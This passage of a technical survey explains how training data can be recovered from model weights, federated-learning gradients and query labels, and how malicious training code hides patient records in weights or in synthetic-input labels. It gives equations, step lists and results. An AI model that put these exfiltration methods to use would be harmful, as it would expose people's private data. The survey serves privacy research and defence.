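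Neural networks don't allow such a neat solution. If training involves no randomness, the attacker can test a guess about the missing record by training on it and checking whether the result matches the published weights. There are far too many possible pictures to try them all, so Balle and colleagues trained a second network to go from the weights to the picture:

1. Add one extra picture to the known records and train a model with the target's method and starting weights.
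2. Repeat this with thousands of different extra pictures.
3. Train a "reconstructor" network that takes the weights of one of these models as its input and outputs the extra picture.
4. Give the reconstructor the weights of the target model.

The researchers measured the average squared difference between the pixels of the true picture and the reconstruction. As a baseline, they used the most similar picture the attacker already had. The table shows average errors over 1,000 missing pictures.

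| Source of the picture | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Most similar picture already known | 0.0232 | 0.0291 |
| Reconstruction from the weights | 0.0089 | 0.0049 |
| Reconstruction from the model's answers | 0.0110 | 0.0198 |
| Reconstruction from the weights, starting weights unknown | 0.0695 | 0.0931 |

Using the weights instead of the answers cut the error by about three quarters on photographs, but only slightly on digits. The answers in this test were the model's raw scores for several hundred pictures, and raw scores reveal more than labels would.

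The attack worked on models with little overfitting, whose training and test accuracy differed by less than one percentage point on digits and less than five on photographs. But the attacker had to know the starting weights. Without them, the reconstructions were worse than the baseline, and training five million models on digits to cover different starting points didn't help. A hospital that starts from secret random weights is therefore protected from this attack, but not one that adapts a public model by a method the attacker can repeat.

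The models were also small and easy to study. The photograph classifier had 55,000 parameters and classified only 40% of new pictures correctly. The researchers used all the records at every training step, which removed the randomness of batches. The attack on photographs did not beat the baseline when the classifier used ReLU, a very common way of computing a unit's output. The experiments show that ordinary training can leave enough information in the weights to reconstruct one picture, but few attackers will be able to use it.

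### Reconstruction from the weights alone

The attack by Haim and colleagues (2022) does not require knowing any of the records. It uses the same equation as the ImpMIA attack, in which the weights are a sum of contributions from the training records, each multiplied by a coefficient. In ImpMIA, the attacker has the candidate records and solves only for the coefficients. In the attack by Haim and colleagues, the attacker starts with invented pictures and adjusts them and their coefficients together until the sum comes close to the published weights. According to Golbari and colleagues, this recovered dozens of training pictures almost pixel for pixel from networks with two classes. Haim and several of the same colleagues later helped extend the attack to more classes and to models built on pretrained ones.

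So far, these attacks work only on training sets of up to a few thousand records and mostly on simple networks. Part of the reason is that records far from the boundary have coefficients of zero in the equation, so they can't be recovered from it. The equation also describes an end point that real training only approaches, and the theory doesn't cover every architecture. Each parameter supplies only one equation, while a small colour photograph from CIFAR-10 has 3,072 unknown values. A thousand such pictures have about three million, so if the model has far fewer parameters, many different sets of pictures may fit its weights equally well.

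### Attackers who see the training updates

A trained model's weights combine the effects of all the training records over many steps. In federated learning, a hospital may instead send out an update computed from a few dozen patients. If this update is a gradient, it can contain the patients' records almost verbatim.

To see why, take a linear layer, which multiplies its input *x* by a matrix of weights *W* and adds a vector of constants *b*, called biases. Its *i*-th output is

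$$z_i = \sum_j W_{ij}x_j + b_i.$$

By the chain rule, the gradients of the loss *L* for a single record are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}\,x_j \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b_i} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}.$$

Dividing one by the other leaves the input:

$$x_j = \frac{\partial L/\partial W_{ij}}{\partial L/\partial b_i},$$

as long as the bias gradient isn't zero. If the gradient is 0.2 for the bias and 12.4 for the weight attached to age, then Anna is 62. When the linear layer is the first in the network, *x* is her whole record. In a later layer, it is only the network's internal representation of her.

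With a batch of patients, each gradient is a sum over all of them, so the same division gives a weighted average of their records. But a patient for whom a ReLU unit outputs zero adds nothing to that unit's gradients, so a unit that is active only for Anna still reveals her record exactly.

Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, adapted a technique from codes that repair lost data. In these codes, solving for one missing piece and subtracting it can make other pieces easy to solve. Their passive attacker used a single round of gradients to recover 94% to 100% of the images in ImageNet batches of up to 128, along with their labels. Earlier attacks of this kind recovered only about half of a batch of 100, even when the attacker controlled the network's parameters.

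When there is no convenient formula, the attacker can search instead. *Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation* (2026) describes the usual method. The attacker starts with a random batch *B*, computes the gradient it would produce, and adjusts *B* to bring this closer to the gradient of the true batch *B*\*:

$$\min_B\ \mathcal{D}\big(\nabla_\theta L(B),\ \nabla_\theta L(B^*)\big),$$

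where $\mathcal{D}$ measures the distance between the two gradients. This suits pictures, because a pixel can change a little at a time. Text is harder because there is nothing halfway between two words, so newer attacks combine the gradients with a search over possible sentences.

A server can still recover training text when participants train for longer between updates. *SOMP* (2026) reports an attack on GPT-2 by a server that receives updates only after several passes over the local data. Even after ten passes, the recovered film reviews scored 94 out of 100 for matching pairs of words. A server can extract more by tampering with the model it sends out, though *TIGER* (2026) notes that participants who audit the model may detect the tampering.

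Another participant sees less than the server, because it receives only a model that combines everyone's updates. Nasr and colleagues ran membership tests with four participants, in which a passive server correctly judged whether a CIFAR-100 picture had been used to train a DenseNet model 79.2% of the time, and a passive participant 72.2%. On the Texas hospital stays, the figures were 66.4% and 62.4%, both lower than for the gradient attack on a model trained in one place. In one set of tests, a participant's accuracy fell from 89.0% with two participants to 67.2% with five.

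In November 2026, however, Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*, showed that a passive participant can recover other participants' text word for word. If one of several hospitals training a text generator together wanted to read the others' letters, the attack would go as follows:

1. Compare the model before and after a round. With a known learning rate, the difference gives the average gradient, and subtracting the hospital's own share leaves the average for the others.
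2. List the tokens in the others' text. In many models, each token has its own row of input weights, and only tokens that appeared in the data have a gradient there.
3. Assemble these tokens into candidate sentences, guided by the gradients of the output layer and by how fluent the model finds each sentence.
4. Compute the gradients that each candidate would have produced. Accept it if they appear in the update in the same proportion for at least three of its tokens, including one near the end.
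5. Subtract the accepted sentences' gradients from the update and start again with what is left.

Shrikanth and colleagues tested this on 128 snippets of film reviews from four participants, each up to 16 tokens long, using a model with 160 million parameters. The attack recovered 100 snippets exactly and produced no false ones. The first pass found 51, and the repeated subtraction found the other 49. Earlier attacks recovered no exact sentences in any of the researchers' tests. One of the best earlier attacks fails once the number of tokens approaches the width of the model's layers, and in this test the number of tokens was more than twice that width.

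Precision falls below the 100% claimed in the abstract when texts are longer. On company emails, 80% of the accepted sentences were correct with texts of up to 64 tokens, and 67% with texts of up to 96. The share of text recovered also falls as more people's data goes into each update. It was a little over 40% with 512 film-review snippets and approached zero in the largest tests. The full attack works only on models such as Pythia and GPT-J, which run two parts of each layer in parallel, and a reduced version for other designs is less precise. A typical discharge letter is several times longer than the texts in these tests, so one hospital might recover sentences from another's letters but not a whole letter.

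## How can training code hide data in a model's weights?

The attacks described so far recover whatever ordinary training happens to leave in a model. An attacker who writes the training code can instead make it store chosen records in the hospital's model, then read them back once the hospital publishes the weights. This works even if the model doesn't overfit, and the attacker needs no shadow models or list of candidate patients.

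### The malicious provider

Suppose the hospital has no machine learning specialists, so it gets its training program from an outside company and, as a precaution, runs it on a computer with no internet connection. Like the malicious provider that Song and colleagues study, the company then can't watch the training run or receive messages from its code. Song and colleagues also assume that the hospital erases everything except the model after training. The records can therefore leave only inside the model, which must first pass the hospital's validation.

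Within these limits, the provider controls the whole pipeline. Song and colleagues kept the standard training algorithm and changed only the steps around it, for example by changing the regulariser or editing the finished parameters. They considered marketplaces such as Algorithmia, where developers charged customers to run their training programs and didn't have to show the code. An attacker could also tamper with an honest developer's library.

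Running other people's code is still routine. Nearly half of the top 60 text-generation models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, require users to run code that comes with the model, according to *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). The malicious code could also be an add-on that speeds up training, as in *(A)iSpy* (Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), although that attack hides the training settings in the weights rather than the training records.

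Perhaps few users check such code. In *Don't Trust the AI Ecosystem*, Kim, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) gave 30 final-year software students a face-recognition task with training code that secretly stored pictures in the model. Five students tried to inspect the code, and one found the malicious part, with help from an AI review tool. The students knew little about deep learning, so specialists might do better.

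Song and colleagues compare membership inference to a side channel and their own attack to a covert channel. In a side channel, a system leaks information by accident, as when a chip's power consumption reveals a secret key. The eavesdropper has to interpret a noisy signal. In a covert channel, a sender and a receiver cooperate to pass messages through something not meant for communication. Here, the training code is the sender, the provider is the receiver, and the model carries the message. Because the provider designed the code, it knows where to look in the model and how to decode the data.

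The provider can also choose what information to hide in the weights. Suppose the provider's code includes a numbered list of the city's million residents. Each resident's number fits in 20 bits, so the code could list all 10,000 patients in 25 kilobytes. The provider would then know exactly who was in the training set, without the false positives that membership inference produces.

### Low-order bits, correlations and signs

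Song and colleagues tested three ways of storing data in parameters that the provider can later read.

The simplest uses the **low-order bits**. A standard parameter is a 32-bit number, with one bit for its sign, eight for its scale and 23 for its digits. Most models work almost as well with far fewer digits. After normal training, the code overwrites the lowest *b* bits of each parameter with compressed training data. A model with ℓ parameters can then hold

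$$\text{payload} = \ell \times b \ \text{bits}.$$

With *b* = 22, only one bit of the digits survives, so a parameter of 0.7 could end up anywhere between 0.5 and 0.75.

Even this did little harm to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into 20 topics. Its 2.6 million parameters had room for 57 million bits of hidden data, or about 7 megabytes. That was enough to hold 70% of the training posts in compressed form, and the provider could recover them without error. Test accuracy was 80.60%, against 80.58% for the unmodified model. In a second version of the classifier, trained by logistic regression, accuracy fell from 80.51% to 80.40%.

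The 70% figure comes from a model that was unusually large for the amount of data, with a separate weight for each of 130,000 words in each topic. An image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 had only 460,000 parameters, and its accuracy dropped significantly when the code used more than 18 bits of each. At 18 bits, the parameters held 8.3 million bits of hidden data, less than 1% of the size of the uncompressed training pictures. The hospital's records are much smaller than pictures. If each is 200 bytes, all 10,000 would fit in the lowest 16 bits of a million parameters.

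The **correlation** method stores data during training. Let $s_i$ be the value that the code wants to store in parameter $\theta_i$, such as the brightness of one pixel. The code adds a term to the loss:

$$C(\theta,s) = -\lambda_c\,\frac{\left|\sum_i(\theta_i-\bar\theta)(s_i-\bar s)\right|}{\sqrt{\sum_i(\theta_i-\bar\theta)^2}\ \sqrt{\sum_i(s_i-\bar s)^2}}.$$

The bars denote averages, and the fraction is the strength of the correlation between the parameters and the data, from 0 to 1. Because of the minus sign, training lowers the loss by raising the correlation, and $\lambda_c$ sets the weight of this goal relative to accurate predictions. If the correlation reached 1, the parameters would be a rescaled copy of the data. The provider rescales the parameters to the range from 0 to 255 and reads them as pixels. If the correlation is negative, the picture comes out with light and dark inverted.

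The **sign** method stores one bit per parameter, with a positive number standing for 1 and a negative number for 0. If $s_i$ is the desired sign, +1 or −1, the extra term is

$$P = \frac{\lambda_s}{\ell}\sum_{i\,:\,\theta_i s_i<0}|\theta_i|.$$

The sum covers only the parameters with the wrong sign, and $\lambda_s$ sets the strength of the penalty. Each of these parameters adds to the loss in proportion to its size, so training pushes it towards zero and usually past zero to the correct sign. Both extra terms look much like ordinary regularisers.

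Song and colleagues compared the two methods on a network that classified faces by gender. The correlation method stored 200 greyscale faces with an average error of 15 brightness levels out of 255, and accuracy fell by 0.16 percentage points. The sign method needs eight parameters for each pixel, so it stored only 25 faces, but the average error was 0.15 levels and accuracy didn't fall. Results were worse on harder tasks. On CIFAR-10, the correlation method lowered accuracy by 1.8 points and left an average error of 30 levels.

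Small errors matter more in text. The sign method gave each word a 17-bit number, so a single wrong bit produced a different word. In one film review, "female trouble" was recovered as "bloch trouble". The correlation method spread each word over 20 parameters, which made it more tolerant of errors. With one classifier of film reviews, 98% of the words recovered by the correlation method were in the original, compared with 76% for the sign method.

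### Written bits and learned bits

Twenty-two bits per parameter is far more than the two to four that language models typically learn. The figures differ because a learned bit has to affect the model's answers. Otherwise, training couldn't set it and a query couldn't reveal it. A bit written into the low end of a parameter is only stored there and hardly affects the answers. Morris and colleagues found that extra precision barely increases what a model learns, so the provider can overwrite the extra bits with little effect on the model's answers.

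The correlation and sign methods encode the data in the model's parameters during training, and the provider then reads it directly from those parameters. None of the three methods works if the hospital offers only a query service. Song and colleagues designed a separate attack for that case.

### Running a classifier backwards

In *Transpose Attack*, Amit, Levy and Mirsky (2023) trained networks to learn the payload. A classifier of CIFAR-10 photographs takes in 3,072 pixel values and produces ten scores. In the simplest kind of network, each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights *W*. Swapping the rows and columns of *W* gives its transpose, which maps an input the size of the layer's output to an output the size of the layer's input. Running the transposed layers in reverse order therefore turns ten numbers into a picture. Amit and colleagues worked out similar reversals for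 convolutional networks and transformers.

Both directions use the same weights. Training alternates between a forward step, which improves the classification, and a backward step, which reduces the error

$$\sum_{c}\sum_{i}\big\lVert h_\theta(I(i,c)) - x_{ic}\big\rVert.$$

Here $x_{ic}$ is picture *i* of class *c*, $h_\theta$ is the network run backwards, and $I(i,c)$ is a short vector that indexes the picture. Anyone who has the weights and knows the numbering can go through the indices and recover the pictures.

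The indices for pictures of the same class lie close together, so the network can reuse what those pictures have in common. In one test on handwritten digits, this reduced the error by about 40%. The number of pictures a network can hold therefore depends heavily on how alike they are. A network with three layers of 1,024 units stored all 60,000 digits in its training set. A larger network stored more than 21,000 pictures of 800 people's faces. Two other networks stored at least 5,000 of CIFAR-10's varied photographs in recognisable form.

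The recovered pictures became less accurate as their number grew. Amit and colleagues tested how useful they were for training a new model. A classifier trained on 1,024 recovered CIFAR-10 photographs was 53% accurate, about the same as one trained on the originals. With 4,096 photographs, accuracy was 61%, compared with 79% for the originals. Worse pictures may still be enough for an attacker who only wants to identify people.

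Training a model to both classify and store data can also ruin the classifier. In *High-Capacity Robust Medical Image Exfiltration via Neural Network Weight Replacement*, Thellier, Li and colleagues (2026) used the Transpose attack to store 100 chest X-rays in a 30-megabyte model that detects disease. The model's AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.49, no better than guessing, so a hospital that tested it would have rejected it.

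Slight random noise in the weights erases data hidden in their low-order bits but hardly affects pictures the network has learned. An attacker can also retrieve learned pictures without the weights if they train the network to output them in an ordinary forward pass, as in *Memory Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks* (2024).

### Compressed scans

Medical scans are much larger than the pictures in these tests. A typical abdominal CT scan has about 100 slices of 512 by 512 pixels and takes up roughly 50 megabytes. *Data Exfiltration by Compression Attack* (Li, Ayache and Delingette, 2025) describes using a neural network to compress such scans until they are small enough to hide.

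The attacker here is a researcher with access to a data lake, a secure store where outsiders can train models on hospital data but export only the finished model. Unlike the malicious provider, this attacker can see the scans, but a provider's training code could carry out the same steps unattended. An encoder network compresses each scan into a short code, and a decoder network rebuilds the scan from it. In one version, the attacker brings in a ready-made encoder and keeps the decoder outside. In the other, the attacker trains both inside the data lake and exports the decoder as part of the model. This makes the exported file larger but gives better images, because the encoder is trained on the scans it compresses.

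The codes for CT scans were about 67 times smaller than the same scans after ordinary lossless compression. Li, Ayache and Delingette stored the codes in the lowest 16 bits of each parameter, which changes a parameter by less than 1%, or as extra entries in the model file. They estimate that a 300-megabyte file can carry at least 100 scans, or about 5 gigabytes of uncompressed CT data. The rebuilt images scored about 0.996 on a measure of visual similarity where 1 means identical. New models trained on the rebuilt images to outline livers and brain tumours did well on real scans.

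This attack doesn't depend on what the model does, because the model only stores the codes. The size of the model file limits how much data the attack can hide, and many common image models are larger than 500 megabytes.

### Data in the weights before training starts

Two attacks from 2026 put the pictures into the model before training and let the rest of the model adapt to them. The attack in the study by Kim and colleagues, called GradLock, scales each pixel value down to a hundredth and writes it into a weight near the end of the network. During training, the code blocks any change to these weights by setting their gradients to zero:

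$$\nabla_W \mathcal{L} \leftarrow \nabla_W \mathcal{L} \odot (1 - M).$$

The mask *M* is 1 for weights that hold pixels and 0 for all others, and ⊙ multiplies the entries one by one. The locked weights still take part in every prediction, so training adjusts the free weights to compensate for them. To recover a picture, the attacker reads the locked weights and multiplies them by 100.

The recovered pictures were virtually identical to the originals. Locking about half of the layer's weights made room for 146 colour pictures of 64 by 64 pixels and reduced test accuracy by only 0.2%, to 88.7%. Locking 82.5% made room for 246 pictures and reduced accuracy by 0.9%, to 88.1%.

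These small drops in accuracy depended on the final part of the network being wide enough to have spare weights to lock. When Kim and colleagues used three or four narrower layers there, accuracy fell by more than 7% in some cases. GradLock also wastes space by storing each eight-bit pixel value in a 32-bit parameter, so one small picture takes up 12,288 parameters.

Thellier and colleagues store pictures much more compactly. Their encoder turns each slice of a scan into 512 numbers, which they use as starting weights for an ordinary medical model. They then train all the model's weights as usual. This shifts the stored numbers, but a decoder can still rebuild the slice because the researchers trained it to work from numbers with added noise. Small changes to the numbers only make the picture less accurate, whereas a few wrong bits can make a conventionally compressed file unreadable.

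A 30-megabyte model has about 7.8 million parameters. A brain scan of 153 slices, at 512 parameters per slice, takes up 78,336 of them, so 99 scans nearly fill the model. Thellier and colleagues report that the model could still outline tumours at this capacity, but that the recovered pictures became less accurate as it filled up. Their detailed scores come from models in which the codes used only about a tenth of the parameters. Even then, brain slices scored 0.83, chest X-rays 0.64 and abdominal CT slices 0.53 on a scale where 1 means identical.

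A decoder that rebuilds tens of thousands of pixels from 512 numbers has to fill in much of the detail based on the scans it was trained on, so some of what looks like the patient's anatomy may come from other people. Thellier and colleagues didn't test whether the rebuilt scans could identify patients or support a diagnosis.

### Comparing the methods

The table gives one test of each method. SSIM measures how similar two images are, and Dice measures how much the model's outline of a tumour overlaps the true one. Both have a maximum of 1. The models and data differ between tests, so only the two brain-scan rows allow a fairly direct comparison.

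| Method | Stored data | Fidelity | Effect on the main task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-order bits | 57 million bits of text in 2.6 million parameters | Exact | Accuracy between 0.02 points higher and 0.11 lower |
| Correlation | 200 greyscale faces in 460,000 parameters | Average error of 15 levels out of 255 | Accuracy 0.16 points lower |
| Signs | 25 greyscale faces in 460,000 parameters | Average error of 0.15 levels out of 255 | No loss of accuracy |
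| Transpose | 100 chest X-rays in 30 MB | SSIM 0.69 | AUC down from 0.76 to 0.49 |
| Compression | 67 brain scans in 30 MB | SSIM 0.95 | Dice unchanged at 0.77 |
| GradLock | Room for 146 small colour pictures in about half of one layer | SSIM 1.00 | Accuracy 0.2% lower |
| Codes as starting weights | 1,641 brain slices in a tenth of 30 MB | SSIM 0.83 | Dice down from 0.77 to 0.74 |

Thellier and colleagues appear to compare different units when they present their 1,641 images as a much higher capacity than the compression attack's 67. Their images are single slices that make up about 11 brain scans, whereas the 67 are almost certainly whole scans. The figures from Li, Ayache and Delingette imply that a compressed brain scan takes up about a quarter of a megabyte, so the lowest 16 bits of the parameters in a 30-megabyte model would hold about 60 scans.

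The newer method can hide at most 99 whole scans, compared with 67 for the older one, but its pictures are less accurate. Its main advantage is that the pictures remain recognisable after changes to the weights that destroy low-order bits.

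## How can added training examples make a model's labels reveal its data?

A malicious provider can steal patients' records even if the hospital keeps its classifier's weights private and answers each query with a single label. The provider's code also prepares the training data, so it can add meaningless inputs whose labels encode the records. Once the model has learned those labels, the provider sends it the same inputs and decodes the records from the labels it returns. Song and colleagues call this the capacity-abuse attack because it uses capacity that the model doesn't need for its real task.

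### From secret bits to labels and back

The attack has six steps.

1. The code selects the records to steal and writes them as a string of bits.
2. It cuts the string into pieces that each fit into one label.
3. For each piece, it generates one synthetic input by a fixed recipe. The recipe uses pseudorandom numbers, which look random but come out the same for anyone who has the key. The provider puts the key in the code and keeps a copy.
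4. It gives each synthetic input the label whose number matches the next piece. In the hospital's model, "needs intensive care" could stand for 1 and "doesn't need it" for 0.
5. It trains the model in the normal way on the real and synthetic inputs together.
6. After the release, the provider generates the same inputs in the same order, sends them to the model, and turns the labels back into bits.

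With *c* classes, each query returns

$$\lfloor \log_2 c \rfloor \ \text{bits},$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. That is one bit for two classes, three for ten and four for 20.

For image classifiers, Song and colleagues had good results with black pictures in which one pixel has a pseudorandom brightness. The code goes through the pixels one by one, and it can light several at once if single pixels don't give enough pictures.

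The code changes only the augmentation step. The training algorithm, loss and regulariser are standard, and the code does not modify the parameters after training. A reviewer who checked only those parts would find nothing wrong.

### Why the two tasks don't conflict

The labels of the synthetic inputs look random, so the model can only memorise them. The networks that Zhang and colleagues trained on random labels failed on new pictures, but only because those labels had replaced the true ones. In the capacity-abuse attack, every real record keeps its true label, and the synthetic inputs resemble no real record. A model with enough parameters can fit both sets of labels. The hospital validates the model only on real patients, so it never tests whether the model has memorised the synthetic inputs' labels.

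The mechanism is easiest to see in a linear classifier that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. It has one weight for each word, adds up the weights of the words in a review, and answers "positive" if the total is above zero. If a document contains only word *j*, the answer is simply

$$f_\theta(x) = \mathrm{sign}(\theta_j).$$

Training on one-word documents stores one bit in the sign of each word's weight. The sign method works similarly, but here the provider can read the bit with a query. A real review has many words, so the classifier can still label it correctly when a few of the weights have the wrong sign.

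Neural networks also seem to represent the tasks separately. Song and colleagues plotted the last-layer outputs of a CIFAR-10 network, and the real and synthetic inputs formed separate clusters for each class. In a later summary, *What Are Machine Learning Models Hiding?*, Shmatikov and Song conclude that the hidden task doesn't affect accuracy because the model represents it separately. The original experiments don't support a claim that strong, since accuracy fell by more than a percentage point in several of them.

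### Faces from a one-bit answer

Song and colleagues also tried this attack on their gender classifier. Each greyscale face had 50 by 50 pixels. Pixel brightness runs from 0 to 255, which takes eight bits, but the researchers rounded it to 16 levels, which take four. One face therefore needs

$$50 \times 50 \times 4 = 10{,}000 \ \text{bits},$$

and with two classes that means 10,000 synthetic inputs in training and 10,000 queries afterwards. With 110,000 synthetic inputs, the model leaked 11 faces, and with 170,000 it leaked 17. At the prices that Choquette-Choo and colleagues cite for queries, each face would cost about a dollar.

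The table shows the results for all four image classifiers. LFW and FaceScrub are collections of face photographs. The error is the average difference in brightness between the original and recovered pixels, on a scale from 0 to 255.

| Task | Bits per label | Synthetic inputs | Pictures leaked | Change in test accuracy (points) | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, LFW | 1 | 34,000 | 3 | +0.20 | 18.6 |
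| Gender, LFW | 1 | 58,000 | 5 | +0.34 | 22.4 |
| Gender, FaceScrub | 1 | 110,000 | 11 | −0.36 | 10.8 |
| Gender, FaceScrub | 1 | 170,000 | 17 | −0.50 | 11.4 |
| Objects, CIFAR-10 | 2 | 49,000 | 25 | −0.69 | 7.6 |
| Objects, CIFAR-10 | 2 | 98,000 | 50 | −1.41 | 8.1 |
| Identity, FaceScrub | 4 | 55,000 | 22 | −2.62 | 7.6 |
| Identity, FaceScrub | 4 | 110,000 | 44 | −3.72 | 8.1 |

Much of the error comes from rounding. If the attacker decodes each of the 16 levels as the lowest brightness in its range, rounding alone produces an average error of about 7.5. In that case, the CIFAR-10 and identity models must have returned nearly every synthetic label correctly. On LFW, an error of 18.6 would mean roughly one answer in 20 was wrong. Wrong answers can be conspicuous, because a mistake in the highest of a pixel's four bits changes its brightness by 128 on a scale of 0 to 255. The researchers still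 found the recovered faces recognisable.

A model with more classes leaks more data per label but loses more accuracy. The identity model distinguished 530 people, so in theory each label could carry nine bits. Song and colleagues used only four, because with more bits the labels became too fine-grained for training to converge. With 110,000 synthetic inputs, this model leaked four times as many faces as the gender model but lost ten times as much accuracy.

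The hospital might not notice a loss of three or four points of accuracy. It would have to know how accurate the model would be without the added examples, and if it has only ever used the provider's code, it has nothing to compare the model with.

### What the attacker has to know

To attack an image classifier, the provider only needs to know the format of the pictures. A text classifier is harder to attack because it ignores words that weren't in its training data. The provider therefore has to build the synthetic documents from words in the model's vocabulary.

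Song and colleagues first assumed that the attacker has the exact vocabulary of the training texts. They stole the first 100 words of each document, which took 1,700 bits at 17 bits per word. The film-review classifiers have two classes and return one bit per label, so each review required 1,700 synthetic inputs. The newsgroup classifiers have 20 classes and return four bits per label, so each post required 425 inputs. With 75,000 inputs, the attack recovered text from 44 reviews, and between 86% and 89% of the recovered words were in the originals. With 33,000 inputs, it recovered text from 79 newsgroup posts, and 95% to 99% of the recovered words were in the originals. The classifiers' accuracy fell by about one percentage point on the reviews and by less on the posts.

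The researchers then replaced the exact vocabulary with 67,000 words from public sources and made each synthetic document from 50 of these words chosen at random. They had to leave out any word in the stolen texts that wasn't on the public list. For newsgroup posts, 94% of the words were correct whether they used 11,000 or 22,000 inputs, but one classifier lost 2.5 points of accuracy with the larger number.

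Accuracy fell more for the film reviews as the number of inputs grew. With 24,000 inputs, 79% of the recovered words were correct for one type of classifier and 87% for the other. With 36,000, the figures dropped to 44% and 49%, probably because the synthetic documents interfere with each other. A one-word document has its own weight, but two documents of 50 random words may share words, and a weight that gives one document the right label can give the other the wrong one.

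Those last figures understate the leak. Each word from the public list takes 18 bits, all of which must be right. If errors are independent, getting 44% of the words right requires about 95.5% of the labels to be right. The provider could use some of the bits for an error-correcting code and repair many of the mistakes.

The hospital's records are rows in a table rather than pictures or text. Siposova (2023), in *Data Exfiltration Attacks and Defenses in Neural Networks*, adapted the attack to such data. She compared attackers who know how the values in each column are distributed with attackers who don't and fill in synthetic records uniformly at random. A provider with some knowledge can make the synthetic records look like real ones or unlike them. Her training code has access to both the synthetic inputs and the true records, so it can check after every pass how much an attacker would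 recover. It stops when the match is perfect or after 120 passes.

Another obstacle is that a query service may return names instead of numbers. If the service returns "frog", the provider has to know which number the training code assigned to frogs, and ten classes allow 3.6 million different assignments. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Capacity Abuse Attack of Deep Learning Models Without Need of Label Encodings*, report a version of the attack that always recovered the assignment in tests on handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10. A provider may not need a special method if the code gives the first ten synthetic inputs the numbers 0 to 9 in order, because the results of those ten queries would reveal which name goes with each number.

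### Model size and the number of labels

If the attack uses spare capacity, smaller models should leak less. Song and colleagues tested this on the LFW gender classifier with 11,000 synthetic inputs, enough to encode one face. They varied the number of filters, or pattern detectors, in the last convolutional layer from 16 to 112. The small and large networks were about equally accurate on real faces, but the small ones got many more of the synthetic labels wrong, so an attacker would recover the encoded face less accurately from them.

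The attack still stores far less data than writing directly into the weights. Song and colleagues stole 132,000 bits through the labels of a newsgroup classifier, while the low-order bits of its parameters had room for 57 million. The FaceScrub gender model had 460,000 parameters and held 170,000 stolen bits, or 0.37 bits per parameter. The identity model held 0.88 bits per parameter, close to the 0.78 that *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* measured with random labels.

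But a provider who chooses carefully doesn't need much room. If 5% of the hospital's 10,000 training patients are HIV-positive, there are 500 of them. If the code again gives each city resident a 20-bit number, the list of these patients takes

$$500 \times 20 = 10{,}000 \ \text{bits}.$$

The patient example uses one synthetic input for each real patient. After 10,000 queries, the provider would have the names of all the HIV-positive patients, as long as the model learned every label correctly. In the film-review tests with the exact vocabulary, adding about one synthetic input per real review lowered accuracy by between 0.3 and 0.6 points.

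### Repeating the synthetic inputs

Few researchers have repeated or extended the attack. Al Mamun, Alam and colleagues (2023) tested it most thoroughly in *DeepMem*, pushing it towards the limit of what a model can store. One synthetic input per label worked very poorly when the payload was large for the model, so they trained on about 20 samples of each.

LeNet-5, a small network with 61,000 parameters, reads handwritten digits. It has ten classes, so each label can store one digit from 0 to 9. With 400,000 synthetic samples added to its training data, it returned 97.3% of 20,000 stolen digits correctly, and its accuracy on real handwriting fell by 3.5 points. Another version of the attack needs fewer samples. It starts with a few per label, checks which labels the model gets wrong, and adds samples only for those. It also adds artificial pictures of ordinary handwriting so that the synthetic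 inputs don't outweigh the real task. This version also returned 97.3% of the digits correctly, with about 133,000 samples and a two-point loss of accuracy.

The difference was much greater for ResNet50, a network with 23.5 million parameters, with a payload of 900,000 digits. With a fixed number of samples for each label, accuracy on real CIFAR-10 photographs dropped to 10%, the same as chance. With the adaptive version, accuracy was 88%, about six points below normal. In a smaller test, the same kind of network leaked nine face pictures of 90 by 90 pixels, with brightness rounded to eight levels. It returned 99.9% of the data correctly and lost less than one point of accuracy.

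Al Mamun and colleagues also tried to calculate an upper limit by counting the parameters they could remove from a model without hurting its accuracy. For LeNet-5, they got about 55,000 bits. But 20,000 digits amount to about 66,000 bits, or about 61,000 after allowing for the errors, so the calculation is not a firm limit for an attacker who can accept a small loss of accuracy.

Black pictures with a few bright pixels are easy to spot in a training set. To make the added examples less obvious, Al Mamun and colleagues put small patches on ordinary pictures. The pattern and position of the patches, together with the picture's true class, determine which stolen digit the label stands for. The attacker doesn't know which pictures the code used, so has to put the same patches on other pictures of the same class, which makes the answers less reliable. LeNet-5 gave the right digit 66% of the time,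 and taking the most common answer from ten different pictures raised this to 87%. The model could also hold less stolen data. When it lost about two percentage points of accuracy, LeNet-5 could hold only 2,880 digits of hidden text, compared with 20,000 random digits with the black pictures.

### Using the scores as pixels

A service that returns a score for every class reveals much more per query than one that returns only a label. *Memory Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks* exploits this by training a classifier to output pieces of pictures in place of class scores. A classifier with 100 classes returns 100 numbers, which can represent the brightness of each pixel in a ten-by-ten patch. The attacker sends an artificial picture whose pattern encodes which stolen image, which patch and which colour to return. Twenty-seven queries recover nearly all of a small colour photograph from CIFAR-100.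 Song and colleagues, who extracted two bits per label, needed about 2,000 queries for a greyscale CIFAR-10 picture of the same size.

To reach the higher rate, the provider must add a term to the loss, so the augmentation step is no longer the only difference between the code and a legitimate program. The attacker also needs the raw scores, or at least the probabilities, from which the scores can be estimated. The two tasks also interfere more with each other. A vision transformer with 21 million parameters stored 5,000 photographs with a similarity of 0.915 to the originals, where 1 means identical, but its accuracy fell from 71.4% to 62.2%. Two convolutional networks of similar size stored only 100 to 200 pictures, and less accurately.

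Models that output images are easier to exploit. A segmentation model, which marks regions in a scan, can return a whole image in one query. One such model memorised its entire training set of 3,000 brain scans. The 2026 version of *Memory Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks* reports a 3% drop in segmentation performance. It also applies the attack to federated learning, where a malicious server sends altered training code to the participants and extracts their records from the models they return.

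### Generative models

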